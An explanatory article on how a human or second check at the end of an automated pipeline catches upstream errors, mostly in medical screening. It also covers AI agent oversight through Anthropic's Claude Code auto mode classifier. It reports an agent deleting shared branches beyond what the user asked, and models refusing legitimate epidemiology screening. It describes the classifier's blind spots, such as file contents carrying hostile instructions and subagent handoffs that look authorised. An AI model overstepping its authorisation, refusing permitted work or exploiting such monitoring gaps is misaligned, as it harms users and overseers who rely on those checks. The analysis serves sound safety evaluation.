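# Does a human check at the end of an automated pipeline catch errors made upstream?

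## What does the last reviewer of an automated pipeline see?

In many automated systems, software produces or collects a large number of items, more software screens them, and a person at the end approves, rejects or investigates what gets through. The screening stage, or *filter*, determines whether each item reaches a human and in what form. The human review that follows is the *final check*. Organisations usually put it there as a safeguard against machine error, but how well it works depends heavily on what the filter passes on.

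In skin cancer triage in England, a GP who sees a suspicious mole refers the patient urgently, a healthcare assistant photographs the mole through a magnifying lens, and DERM, software from the London company Skin Analytics, labels the picture. According to *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), guidance from NICE, which advises the National Health Service on new technology, a dermatologist remotely reviews cases labelled cancer or pre-cancer, while patients whose label is benign leave the urgent pathway. These patients may leave without a dermatologist having seen the picture. They are advised to keep watching the lesion and ask again if it changes, according to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*. *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that DERM is going live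 on these terms in all 18 NHS trusts in the South East from autumn 2026.

*Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023) followed DERM, software that labels skin lesions, at hospitals in Birmingham and West Suffolk between July 2021 and October 2022. One of the cancers that an early version labelled benign was a marginal zone lymphoma, a rare cancer of white blood cells, which had visibly changed the patient's skin. DERM has no label for lymphoma, but any of its cancer labels would have sent the case to a dermatologist.

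During that period, dermatologists working with the manufacturer still read every case that DERM had marked for discharge. The lymphoma reached biopsy either because one of them overturned the discharge or because another lesion on the same patient had already kept the case in the pathway. Without the extra reader or another such lesion, the patient is discharged by letter on the basis of DERM's label. The hospital dermatologist, who might well have spotted the problem, never sees the case. The cancer is then found only if the patient notices a change and goes back to the GP.

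### A thousand outputs, fifty of them wrong

In screening, a *positive* is an item that contains what the check is looking for, such as a cancer in a skin clinic or an answer with an error in a batch of AI-written answers. Medical writers also use the word for a test's verdict ("she tested positive"). To avoid confusion, we say instead that the filter *flags* an item, correctly or not. Whether the item is a positive doesn't depend on whether it is flagged.

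Suppose a language model writes 1,000 answers to customers' questions and 50 contain an error. A filter reads all of them and flags 50, of which 40 really are wrong. (The numbers are invented, to keep the arithmetic easy.)

| | Contains an error | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter flags it | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Filter passes it | 10 | 940 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Four measures come straight off this table.

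- *Prevalence* is the share of positives among the items a reviewer sees. For someone reading the whole batch it is 50 in 1,000, or 5%.
- *Sensitivity* is the share of positives that a check catches: 40 of 50, or 80%.
- *Specificity* is the share of sound items that a check correctly leaves alone: 940 of 950, or 98.9%.
- *Positive predictive value* is the share of flagged items that really are positives: 40 of 50, or 80%.

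Sensitivity and positive predictive value are equal here only because the filter happens to flag exactly as many items as there are errors. They measure different things and usually differ widely, as they do in Thomas and colleagues' figures for the newer version of DERM at Birmingham. The software assessed 2,585 lesions, of which 180 were cancers. It labelled 1,024 lesions as cancer, and 178 of those were. Its sensitivity was 98.9%, its specificity 64.8% and its positive predictive value 17.4%. (The other two cancers got a pre-cancer label, so a dermatologist saw them anyway.) If the invented filter had DERM's specificity, it would flag about 334 sound answers along with the 40 wrong ones, and its positive predictive value would drop from 80% to 11%.

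Prevalence matters as much. Lynch (2026), in *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis*, tested three AI models on 200 biopsied lesions, exactly half of which a doctor should not discharge. That proportion is sensible for a test set but much higher than in a clinic, where 6% of urgent referrals turn out to be skin cancer, according to NICE. If a filter had 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, 90% of its flags would be correct on a half-and-half set, but only 36% would be correct at 6% prevalence.

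When errors are rare, the share of passed answers that are sound can also make a filter look better than it is. In the invented batch, that share is 98.9% even though the filter missed one error in five, because 95% of the answers were sound before filtering. Statisticians call this share the negative predictive value. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* gives a stark example. Four of 346 chest X-rays from an emergency department showed a collapsed lung, and the AI found three of the four, yet its negative predictive value was 99.7%. Stanciuc quotes two company figures for DERM, that it "rules out" skin cancer correctly 99.5% of the time and that it finds about 98% of skin cancers. The second figure is more informative. The first seems to be a negative predictive value, and if so, it should be compared with the result of discharging every patient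 unseen, which would be right 94% of the time at 6% prevalence.

### Three ways to place the human

The filter's verdicts can decide in three ways what the human reads. Under *flagged-only review* the human sees the items that the filter marked as suspicious, and the rest go through unread. Under *passed-only review* the filter blocks or repairs what it marks as suspicious, and the human sees only what it judged sound. Under *full review* the human sees everything, sorted or marked by the filter. The invented batch gives the reviewer three quite different jobs:

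| Arrangement | Items the human reads | Errors among them | Prevalence the human meets | Items no human reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged-only | 50 | 40 | 80% | 950, of which 10 are wrong |
| Passed-only | 950 | 10 | about 1% | 50, of which 10 were sound |
| Full | 1,000 | 50 | 5% | none |

At a minute per item, reviewing only the flagged items takes 50 minutes, and four in five of them contain errors. Reviewing only the passed items takes nearly 16 hours. Compared with reviewing everything, this cuts the reading by 5% but leaves out 80% of the errors, and the reviewer reads an average of 94 sound answers for every wrong one. That would be tedious even if people stayed accurate when errors were this rare, and experiments on visual search suggest that people miss a target more often as it becomes rarer.

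DERM without the extra reader is an example of flagged-only review, and OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents is similar. This kind of review is attractive because it reduces the reviewers' workload. *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases* (Park, Oh and colleagues, 2026) measured how much reading it saves and how much it lowers sensitivity. Three retina specialists had each read 6,904 photographs of the back of the eye, and the researchers calculated what would have happened if the specialists had seen only the images that an AI flagged. They used agreement between two specialists as the truth for judging the third. For diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, the specialists would have read 7% to 8% of the images, and their average sensitivity would have fallen from 91.7% to 88.4%. That loss was larger than the AI's threshold would suggest,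 since the developers had set it on other data to catch 99% of cases. For blocked retinal veins, the specialists would have read about 12% of the images and still caught every case they had caught before.

Savings that large require a filter with high specificity and a condition that most people do not have. In other settings, the filter removes about half the cases. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* cites a real-world sample of more than half a million chest X-rays, of which AI alone handled 54.8%. An analysis for NICE suggested that DERM could roughly halve the number of eligible lesions that go on to a dermatologist in the urgent pathway.

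Email is an everyday example of passed-only review. Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware before it reaches the user, according to Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe*. The user is the final check on the rest, which arrives scattered among ordinary messages. Someone deciding whether to click on a link is doing the job in the middle row of the table, probably at very low prevalence.

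At Birmingham and West Suffolk, people reviewed every case. Hospital dermatologists assessed the cases that DERM referred, and the extra readers assessed those it marked for discharge. Across both hospitals and both versions of the software, Thomas and colleagues' counts add up to 3,344 cases marked for discharge. The extra readers overturned 1,317 of these decisions, and 12 of the overturned cases proved to be cancer, all from the older version.

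Those numbers can support either keeping or dropping the extra reading. The extra readers sent about 110 patients back into the urgent queue for each cancer they found, and with the newer version they found none, so Thomas and colleagues, some of whom work for Skin Analytics, consider the evidence good enough to drop the extra reading. But DERM had marked 12 people with cancer for discharge. NICE cites an estimate that human review would raise overall sensitivity from 95% to around 98%, and it still asks for human review of patients with black or brown skin, on whom there is little data.

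### The medical name for it

Doctors have long run one check after another, and medical statisticians have worked out how this affects accuracy. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) surveys that literature and cites work on repeated screening from as early as 1964. The review uses the term *serial testing* for a design in which the result of one test determines whether the next is done. If everyone gets every test, the design is parallel testing.

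The usual reason for testing in series is cost. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change* gives HIV as the best-known example. A highly sensitive test comes first, to pick up everyone who might be infected, and a highly specific test then confirms the result. Because only people who test positive on the first test take the second, the second can be expensive or slow, as human review is in an automated pipeline.

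When two tests can disagree, the design needs a rule for combining their results, and medicine has two. Under *believe the negative*, the verdict is positive only if both tests are positive. Flagged-only review follows this rule, because an all-clear from either the filter or the human clears the item. Under *believe the positive*, one positive result is enough. Passed-only review follows this rule, because the filter can stop an item and the human can stop what the filter let through. Full review can follow either rule, depending on whose verdict stands when the human and the filter disagree. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* explains that believing the positive raises sensitivity but causes more false alarms, and that believing the negative does the reverse.

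A screening programme for newborns shows how the losses mount up. Cytomegalovirus, a common virus that can pass to a baby before birth, sometimes causes deafness, and some American states test for it only in babies who fail their hearing checks. Schleiss, Panther and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of Overall Sensitivity and Specificity across Different Newborn Screening Algorithms*, calculated what that does. The version they examined has two hearing tests, with sensitivities of 90% and 97%, then a saliva test at 97% and a urine test at 93%. A baby has to come up positive on all four, so the sensitivities multiply:

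0.90 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.93 ≈ 0.79

Every test in the chain catches at least 90% of what it looks for, and the chain catches 79%. (Multiplying like this assumes that the tests miss babies independently of one another, which fails if they tend to miss the same ones.)

Even the 79% applies only to babies who have hearing loss. Schleiss and colleagues assume 500 infected babies in every 100,000 births and calculate that the four-test programme identifies 118 of them, or about 24%. Most of the others hear normally at birth, so nobody tests them for the virus. Both percentages are correct, but a parent asking whether the programme finds infected babies would want the lower one.

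The same goes for any pipeline with a person at the end. What share of the errors that enter does a person or an automated check catch before the items leave, and how would anyone know? This is easy to work out for the 1,000 answers because the table lists all 50 errors. A reviewer who checks only flagged answers doesn't have that table. They see 40 wrong answers and 10 false alarms, but not the other 10 wrong answers, which are among the 950 already sent to customers.

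## Which upstream errors can the last reviewer never catch?

Under flagged-only review, even a perfect reviewer cannot catch the ten wrong answers that the filter passed in the invented batch. The reviewer can catch only the other 40, or 80% of the 50 wrong answers, which is the filter's sensitivity.

Most reviewers will do somewhat worse. *Pipeline sensitivity* is the share of all positives entering a pipeline that it catches by its end. Under flagged-only review it is a product of two numbers:

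pipeline sensitivity = filter's sensitivity × human's sensitivity on the positives that the filter caught

The last term is a *conditional sensitivity* because it excludes errors that the filter missed. It can't exceed 100%, so the product can't exceed the filter's sensitivity. If the reviewer recognises 90% of the flagged errors, the pipeline catches 0.80 × 0.90 = 72%, or 36 of the 50. A perfect reviewer would catch four more. With the original reviewer, a filter that flagged all 50 would allow the pipeline to catch nine more, provided the extra errors were no harder to recognise.

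Under passed-only review, the filter's sensitivity instead sets the minimum share of errors caught. The filter has already stopped 40 of the 50 errors, and the reviewer adds any they find among the other ten. If they find half of those, the total is 45, or 90%. Under full review, the filter sets no limit as long as the reviewer can overrule it.

### A coding agent with two checks

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for each stage of a working pipeline. Claude Code is a coding agent that runs commands and edits files for the user, and by default it asks permission first. In auto mode, introduced in March 2026, a classifier approves or blocks actions in place of the user. Its first stage gives a quick yes or no and is instructed to err towards blocking. If that stage flags an action, a second stage reviews the same material with step-by-step reasoning and makes the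 final decision. Both stages are AI models, but their error rates combine as they would if a human reviewed only flagged items, with the slower model in place of the human.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

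An overeager action goes beyond what the user authorised. In one case in Anthropic's incident log, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a project's code), and it started deleting branches on the shared server.

In the table, the first stage catches 93.4% of the overeager actions and the two stages together catch 83%. The second stage therefore keeps blocking about 89% (0.83 / 0.934) of the overeager actions that the first stage stopped, and releases roughly one in nine. It does better on the synthetic leaks, at about 96%. It also clears about 95% of the false alarms, reducing their rate from 8.5% to 0.4%. For 10,000 harmless actions, that means about 40 wrongful blocks instead of 850.

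That is much more convenient, but it raises the miss rate. The pipeline would miss the 6.6% that never reach the second stage, however good that stage became.

The overeager figures rest on only 52 actions. The 17% miss rate represents about nine of them, which is compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 30%. The 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of actions (three would be 5.8% and four 7.7%), so it may be an average over repeated runs. The 89% estimate depends on five or six actions that the second stage allowed. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards.

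Many actions never reach the classifier's first stage. File reads and searches skip it because they are on a list of safe tools. Edits inside the project folder skip it too, since the user can inspect them later in the project's version history. Anthropic has sensible reasons for this, mainly speed and cost. But the 6.6% covers only the actions the classifier examines. If an agent does damage through an ordinary edit to a project file, neither stage can stop it.

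### Articles that drop out of a literature review

In a systematic review, researchers search databases, discard most articles based on the title and abstract, read the rest in full, and extract data from those that qualify. *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) tested how well AI can do this for seven dangerous pathogens, including Ebola and Zika. Epidemiologists at Imperial College London had already screened the same articles by hand, and the paper treated their decisions as correct.

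The researchers screened papers in three ways with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and measured recall (also called sensitivity). Recall was 0.81 when the model screened abstracts and then full texts, 0.92 when it screened full texts after humans had screened the abstracts, and 0.89 when it screened full texts without an abstract stage.

The 0.92 reflects only the AI's full-text stage. The epidemiologists' final decisions define which articles count as relevant, and those articles had all passed their own abstract screening, so that screening can't lose any relevant articles by this measure. If the AI's full-text stage works equally well in both arrangements, dividing 0.81 by 0.92 suggests that the AI's abstract stage let through about 88% of the relevant articles and discarded the other 12%. Little can be concluded from the gap between 0.92 and 0.89, because the confidence intervals overlap for most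 pathogens.

Skipping the abstract stage raised the running time from about four hours to nine and a half, and the cost of converting articles to text from $37 to $303. It also let in more irrelevant articles. A human can remove those later, whereas screening misses "remove evidence permanently", as the paper puts it. On average, 9,132 articles per pathogen entered the process and 395 reached data extraction. Someone could check the extracted data against those 395 without error and still miss a relevant article among the other 8,700.

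### Mammograms that no radiologist reads

In breast screening, developers have proposed *rule-out devices*, AI systems that remove the least suspicious mammograms from the radiologist's queue. Most of the early evidence comes from retrospective simulations, like the one Park and colleagues ran on eye photographs. In these simulations, researchers count every case the AI would have removed as a negative and keep the radiologist's original reading for the rest.

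Fan, Thompson and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices*, pointed out that this procedure settles part of the answer in advance. It can turn a radiologist's positive verdict into a negative one but never the reverse. The combination's sensitivity can therefore only match the radiologist's or fall below it, and its specificity can only match or rise. Fan and colleagues, most of whom work at the US Food and Drug Administration, illustrated this with an American dataset:

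| Mammograms removed | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.6% | 93.5% |
| 10% | 90.1% | 93.9% |
| 30% | 88.0% | 94.8% |
| 50% | 82.7% | 96.0% |
| 80% | 63.9% | 98.0% |

Whether removing mammograms is worthwhile depends on how much a missed cancer matters compared with a false alarm. Among 10,000 women, of whom about 70 have cancer in this dataset, removing half the mammograms would miss five or six cancers and spare about 250 healthy women a recall. Fan and colleagues used an earlier estimate, inferred from how American radiologists behave, that finding one cancer is worth as much as avoiding 162 false alarms. By that estimate, the harm from the missed cancers is more than three times the benefit of fewer recalls, not counting the reading time saved. Removing only 10% or 20% made no clear difference.

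The simulation assumes that radiologists read the same way as before. But with half the mammograms removed, cancer would be nearly twice as common among the rest, and Fan and colleagues expect radiologists to shift their threshold for recalling a woman. They might then find cancers they had previously missed. A live pipeline could therefore exceed the radiologist's old sensitivity, which is impossible in the simulation, but it could not exceed the device's sensitivity.

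*A deep learning algorithm for reducing false positives in screening mammography* (Pedemonte, Tsue and colleagues, 2022) reports a device's sensitivity separately for the cancers that radiologists had found and for all cancers. The device, from the company Whiterabbit.ai, removed 41.6% of mammograms at the largest American site. Its sensitivity was 100% for the cancers that radiologists had found, though with so few of them the true figure could be as low as 96%. For all 101 cancers it was 97.0%, because the device also removed three that the radiologists had missed. Those three removals did not change the number of cancers found in the simulation, but in a clinic they would have taken away the chance for a more alert radiologist to spot those cancers.

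### How much disease gets past the software

Diabetic eye screening is one of the longest-running examples of this arrangement. Scotland's programme uses software that clears patients whose photographs it classifies as readable and free of retinopathy, and sends everyone else to human graders. Before the software went into national use, Fleming, Goatman and colleagues ran it on photographs of 33,535 patients, which people had already graded (*Automated grading for diabetic retinopathy*, 2010). It would have cleared 12,185 of the patients, or 36.3%.

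The software cleared 127 patients for whom human graders had wanted something more urgent than the usual yearly recall. Seven senior ophthalmologists reviewed those cases. They agreed with the software's decision on 63, judged 37 to be real misses and could not reach a consensus on 27. Fleming and colleagues report the 37 misses as 0.11% of everyone screened, but they are 0.9% of the roughly 4,000 patients who needed prompt action. The software caught every case of proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced stage, but missed 31 of the 1,130 patients (2.7%) who needed referral for maculopathy, which is damage at the centre of the retina. Nobody looked for disease that both the software and the graders had missed, so the true number of misses may be higher.

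In *Deep learning detection of diabetic retinopathy in Scotland's diabetic eye screening programme*, Fleming, Mellor and colleagues tested a newer system proposed as a replacement. It would let more screening episodes (56%) skip human grading, and it missed 348 of 22,948 referable cases (1.5%).

The choice of product matters a great deal, as the largest comparison so far makes clear. Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, in *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (2025), ran eight commercial systems on stored photographs from 201,438 screening visits in north-east London. Human graders had found referable disease in 24,479 of them. Four of the systems show the spread:

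| System | Visits a human would still grade | Referable cases missed |
|---|---|---|
| NEC | 73% | 1.3% |
| EyeArt | 48% | 1.8% |
| Retmarker | 33% | 16.3% |
| MONA | 23% | 15.8% |

With MONA as the filter, nearly 3,900 referable cases would go unread, against about 440 with EyeArt. Most of the missed cases were mild retinopathy with maculopathy. The eight systems missed between 0.5% and 4.2% of proliferative cases, so the one with the highest miss rate would limit later reviewers to catching about 96%. That limit is less worrying because the first human grader in two London programmes missed a similar share, 3.6% of active proliferative cases.

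A filter can also misjudge a case without hiding it from the reviewer. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, checked a random sample of 4,537 patients from more than 600,000 whom an AI had screened in routine use. The AI identified 97.0% of severe or worse cases and labelled the rest moderate. None got an all-clear, so Brant and colleagues put the rate of clinically important misses at zero.

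Repeated screening also gives a pipeline another chance to catch cases it missed. In *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care*, a study from October 2026, the software cleared 75 of 160 patients with mild retinopathy and none of the 25 who needed referral. With only 25 such patients, a true miss rate of around 12% would still be plausible. Mild retinopathy usually threatens sight slowly, and those 75 patients return for another photograph the next year, whereas a wrong answer already sent to a customer isn't checked again.

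For chest X-rays, the field evidence is thinner. According to Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, UK law currently requires a human to sign off every report, so the large datasets come from elsewhere. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* collects them. On 1.3 million X-rays from visa applicants in the United Arab Emirates, an AI would have cleared 71.5% and missed 749 of 19,632 abnormal ones, or 3.8%. On a million X-rays from India, another AI would have cleared 99.8% and missed 1,011 of 3,033 abnormal ones, or a third.

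The review reports much better results for the only large study in live use, from Moscow, with 290 misses among 575,549 X-rays, a sensitivity of 99.9% and no false alarms. The absence of false alarms is suspicious, because the review's table counts all 260,058 X-rays that the AI did not clear as correctly flagged. That would make 45% of the X-rays abnormal, an extraordinary rate for a general population, and the review itself gives a usual range of 1% to 20%. At 1%, the 290 misses would be 5% of the abnormal X-rays, and at 20% they would be 0.25%. It is safer to conclude only that the AI cleared about 315,000 X-rays and that roughly one in 1,100 of those was abnormal.

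### Errors that more reading would not reveal

Dropped items still exist somewhere, so a person could find the errors by going back and reading those items. Other errors stay hidden for different reasons.

A reviewer who sees only the answers that passed a filter can't catch the filter's false alarms. In the invented batch, the reviewer never learns that ten of the blocked answers were correct. Auto mode handles blocked actions similarly. It sends the refusal back to the agent with an instruction to find a safer route, and involves the user only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic reports that the agent usually finds another way, but a user who inspects the finished work can't easily tell whether a mistaken block made the agent give up a better solution. In the epidemiology test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 refused the work altogether, probably because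 content filters reacted to the vocabulary of infectious disease. If a model had refused only one article in fifty, the gap would have been much harder to notice.

An AI stage can also remove the evidence a reviewer needs to catch an error. The epidemiology paper cites research showing that AI summaries of scientific studies omit details that limit the findings, which makes the findings seem to apply more broadly than they do. If a trial included only men over 60 and the summary leaves this out, a reviewer who carefully reads every summary but not the original studies has no reason to object.

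Photographs can lose information in the same way. In *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, a study from June 2026, the AI did not reject a single image for poor quality, while human quality controllers judged 68 images, 18.6% of the total, to be ungradable. A verdict of "no retinopathy" on one of those means little, but it looks exactly like a verdict on a clear photograph. (The AI missed five of the 19 cases of retinopathy in the full set, and three of 15 after the researchers had removed the poor images.)

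Designers sometimes withhold evidence from the reviewer on purpose. Auto mode's classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't use them to persuade the classifier, and the contents because they may carry hostile instructions. As a result, when an agent tries to cancel a particular job on a server, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's name or made it up. When the agent hands work to a second agent, its instructions appear where the user's request would normally be, so whatever it asks for looks authorised. Anthropic therefore checks the task at handover, while it is still recognisable as the first agent's own idea.

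Faults in the task itself are the hardest to see, because every output can be correct. The epidemiology pipeline used English-only screening criteria, and the test covered only articles with freely available full text, about 27% of the epidemiologists' collection. A reviewer could confirm every number extracted from those articles and still have no sign of what a Portuguese study of Zika had found. (The researchers did check about 1,000 articles from behind paywalls and found broadly similar performance, which is reassuring about the AI's accuracy but does nothing for a review that leaves such articles out.)

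The maculopathy cases in Fleming and colleagues' 2010 audit may have a similar explanation. The software detects microaneurysms and dot haemorrhages, tiny bulges and bleeds that are usually the first signs of retinopathy. The patients it wrongly cleared may have had fatty deposits near the centre of the retina but no obvious microaneurysms. If so, the software worked as designed, and the mistake was relying on those first signs to detect the whole disease.

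Even a correct reading of the right image can be an insufficient basis for a decision. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss whose chest X-ray is normal. The patient may still need a CT scan because of the smoking history and symptoms described in the referral. An AI-generated report may not take the referral into account, and under autonomous reporting no radiologist would read either the referral or the X-ray.

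## How much does a human check add when it tends to miss the same errors as the filter?

In the invented batch, the reviewer finds 36 of the 40 errors that the filter flagged. If they read all 1,000 answers with the same care, they would also find five of the ten errors that the filter passed, for a total of 41 out of 50, or 82%.

| | Reviewer finds it | Reviewer misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
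| Filter flags it | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Filter passes it | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 41 | 9 | 50 |

An organisation can learn the totals fairly easily by testing the filter on one labelled sample, which gives 80%, and the reviewer on another, which gives 82%. But how well the pipeline works depends on the four middle cells, and many different sets of numbers in those cells would give the same totals.

### Two sensitivities instead of one

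Let *s* be the filter's sensitivity (0.80 in this batch), and let *a* and *b* be the human's conditional sensitivities on the positives that the filter caught (0.90) and missed (0.50). The pipeline sensitivities are then:

flagged-only review: s × a = 72%

passed-only review: s + (1 − s) × b = 90%

The second formula counts everything the filter stops as caught, so it holds only if someone repairs or discards the blocked items. A wrong answer that goes out after a cosmetic edit counts as a miss. Full review also reaches 90% if either the filter or the human can stop an item. If the human makes the final decision on every item, the result is the human's overall sensitivity, h = s × a + (1 − s) × b, or 82%.

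Many calculations use *h* in place of both *a* and *b*. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* (Pokharel, White and colleagues, 2022) does this for Covid-19, with a rapid test that catches 70% of infections and a laboratory PCR test that catches 90%. Retesting only the positives catches 0.70 × 0.90 = 63%, and retesting only the negatives catches 1 − 0.30 × 0.10 = 97%. Those figures are right if the tests are *conditionally independent*, meaning that the second test is as likely to catch an infection the first one missed as any other. According to *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, people often assume this because it simplifies the mathematics and because manufacturers don't usually report how their tests depend on one another. Similarly, current reporting standards for clinical AI do not appear to require developers to show whether the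 AI and the clinician fail on the same cases, according to *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026).

For the invented batch, assuming independence gives 0.80 × 0.82 = 65.6% for flagged-only review and 1 − 0.20 × 0.18 = 96.4% for passed-only review. The true figures are 72% and 90%, so the first estimate is 6.4 points too low and the second 6.4 points too high. That number is the covariance between the two checks among the positives:

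c = s × (1 − s) × (a − b) = 0.80 × 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.064

flagged-only review: s × h + c

passed-only review: s + h − s × h − c

The last two lines add up to s + h, whatever the covariance. If the filter and the human tend to catch the same errors, flagged-only review therefore gains as much as passed-only review loses. Veterinary researchers worked with this covariance in *Conditional Dependence Between Tests Affects the Diagnosis and Surveillance of Animal Diseases* (Stryhn, Lind and colleagues, 2000), and *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs* uses these formulas to combine blood and faecal tests for an intestinal disease of sheep.

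Dependence helps flagged-only review because the human would have missed many of the errors that the filter drops. If the human would have missed all of them, as in Pedemonte and colleagues' simulation, dropping them doesn't reduce the number of errors caught. In passed-only review, a human with the same blind spots as the filter can't see the errors that remain. A company choosing a filter to save its reviewers' time should therefore want one that misses the same errors they do, while a company choosing a backstop should want one that misses different errors from the filter.

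The covariance can also be negative. *Aggregating multiple test results* gives the example of PCR and antibody tests for Covid-19. Antibodies can take weeks to appear, and by then the virus may have gone and the PCR test is likely to be negative. Someone missed by one test is therefore more likely than average to be caught by the other, so *b* is higher than *a*.

The totals still limit how much the two checks can overlap. The filter catches 40 errors and the reviewer 41, so they can share at most 40. They must share at least 31, because they make 81 catches among only 50 errors. Flagged-only review could therefore catch from 62% to 80% of errors, and passed-only review from 82% to 100%. In general, the share that both checks catch lies between *s* + *h* − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of *s* and *h*. These limits are called the Fréchet bounds, and they can be far apart.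 *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the example of two checks with miss rates of 10% and 5%. Together they miss 0.5% of errors if they are independent, but they could miss as many as 5%. For the two Covid tests, retesting the negatives could catch from 90% to 100% of infections. At the lower end, the rapid test finds nobody whom PCR alone would have missed.

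### Cancers that the AI would have set aside

To fill in the four cells, someone has to run both checks on the same positives. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, did so with 114,229 screening mammograms taken at one American site between 2006 and 2023. Radiologists had already read all of them in ordinary practice. Bernstein and colleagues then scored each one with Mirai, an open-source model that estimates the risk of breast cancer within a year, and simulated its use as a rule-out device. A biopsy confirmed cancer within 12 months of 864 of the mammograms. At a threshold that removes three quarters of all mammograms, the cancers divide as follows:

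| | Radiologist recalled the woman | Radiologist did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI retains the mammogram | 575 | 66 | 641 |
| AI rules it out | 141 | 82 | 223 |
| Total | 716 | 148 | 864 |

The AI's sensitivity is 74.2% and the radiologists' is 82.9%. Radiologists had recalled 89.7% of the women whose cancers the AI retained, but only 63.2% of those whose cancers it ruled out. With 864 cancers, a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

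Under flagged-only review, the programme would have found 575 cancers (66.6%). That is 141 fewer than the radiologists found by reading everything, a large loss even for a change that removes three quarters of the work. If the AI and the radiologists had missed cancers independently, the programme would have found only 531 (61.5%). It would have found 44 more than that because many of the cancers that the AI would have removed were ones the radiologists had missed too.

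If radiologists had read everything and the AI could also have triggered a recall, the programme would have found 782 cancers, or 90.5%. It would have found 95.6% if the AI and the radiologists missed cancers independently of each other. It would also have recalled about 30% of the women without cancer, so nobody would use this threshold that way.

The AI and the radiologists also tended to raise the same false alarms. The AI ruled out 75% of the mammograms from women without cancer, but those accounted for only 63% of the radiologists' false alarms. Unnecessary recalls would therefore have fallen from 9,176 to 3,373, rather than to the 2,296 expected if the two were independent. Stryhn and colleagues describe the corresponding effect on specificity, in which requiring two tests to be positive removes fewer false alarms when both tests raise the same ones.

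The radiologists had read every mammogram without AI, as in Fan and colleagues' simulation, so the 63.2% may not hold in a working pipeline. Mirai analyses only flat images, but for some of the women the radiologists also had tomosynthesis, a mammogram that shows the breast in layers. This probably helped them find some of the cancers that Mirai scored low.

The count of cancers that both radiologists and AI missed also depends on how thoroughly anyone looked for them. Bernstein and colleagues count only those diagnosed within 12 months. The search was more thorough in *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors*, which covers 454 cancers in the opposite breast of women in South Korea who had already had breast cancer. Many of these women had ultrasound along with their mammograms, and ultrasound, MRI and other examinations found the cancers that radiologists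 had not seen on the mammogram. Radiologists and AI both detected 205 of the 454 cancers, AI alone detected 66, radiologists alone detected 38, and neither detected 145.

Here the radiologists caught 76% of the cancers that the AI caught and only 21% of those it missed. Between them, they caught 68% of the cancers, compared with the 81% expected if their misses had been independent. The women and the software differ from those in Bernstein and colleagues' study, so the two values of *b* aren't directly comparable. Still, if ultrasound had followed every American mammogram, the bottom row would almost certainly have contained more than 82 cancers.

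### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for individual subscribers and small teams. In auto mode, a classifier approves or blocks the coding agent's actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the decision with an experiment comparing the classifier with people.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approval did no harm. Auto mode judged the same commands.

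Anthropic gives the totals and the two cells in which only one check blocked the command. The other two follow by subtraction.

| | Tester blocks | Tester approves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocks | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allows | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Auto mode blocked 89.0% of the commands and the testers blocked 13.6%. The testers blocked 14.6% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only six of the 116 it allowed (5.2%). If their decisions had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have blocked about 16 of those 116. By a chi-squared test, chance would produce a gap this large about once in 200 such experiments.

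That calculation treats the 1,053 trials as independent, but they may not be. Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands it used. If many testers saw the same few, the 116 misses could come from a handful of commands that auto mode kept allowing, and the evidence for overlap would be weaker than the test implies. Tiredness is less likely to explain the overlap. Testers blocked less often as their sessions went on, but auto mode's block rate stayed flat, so a long session would not by itself make both miss the same command.

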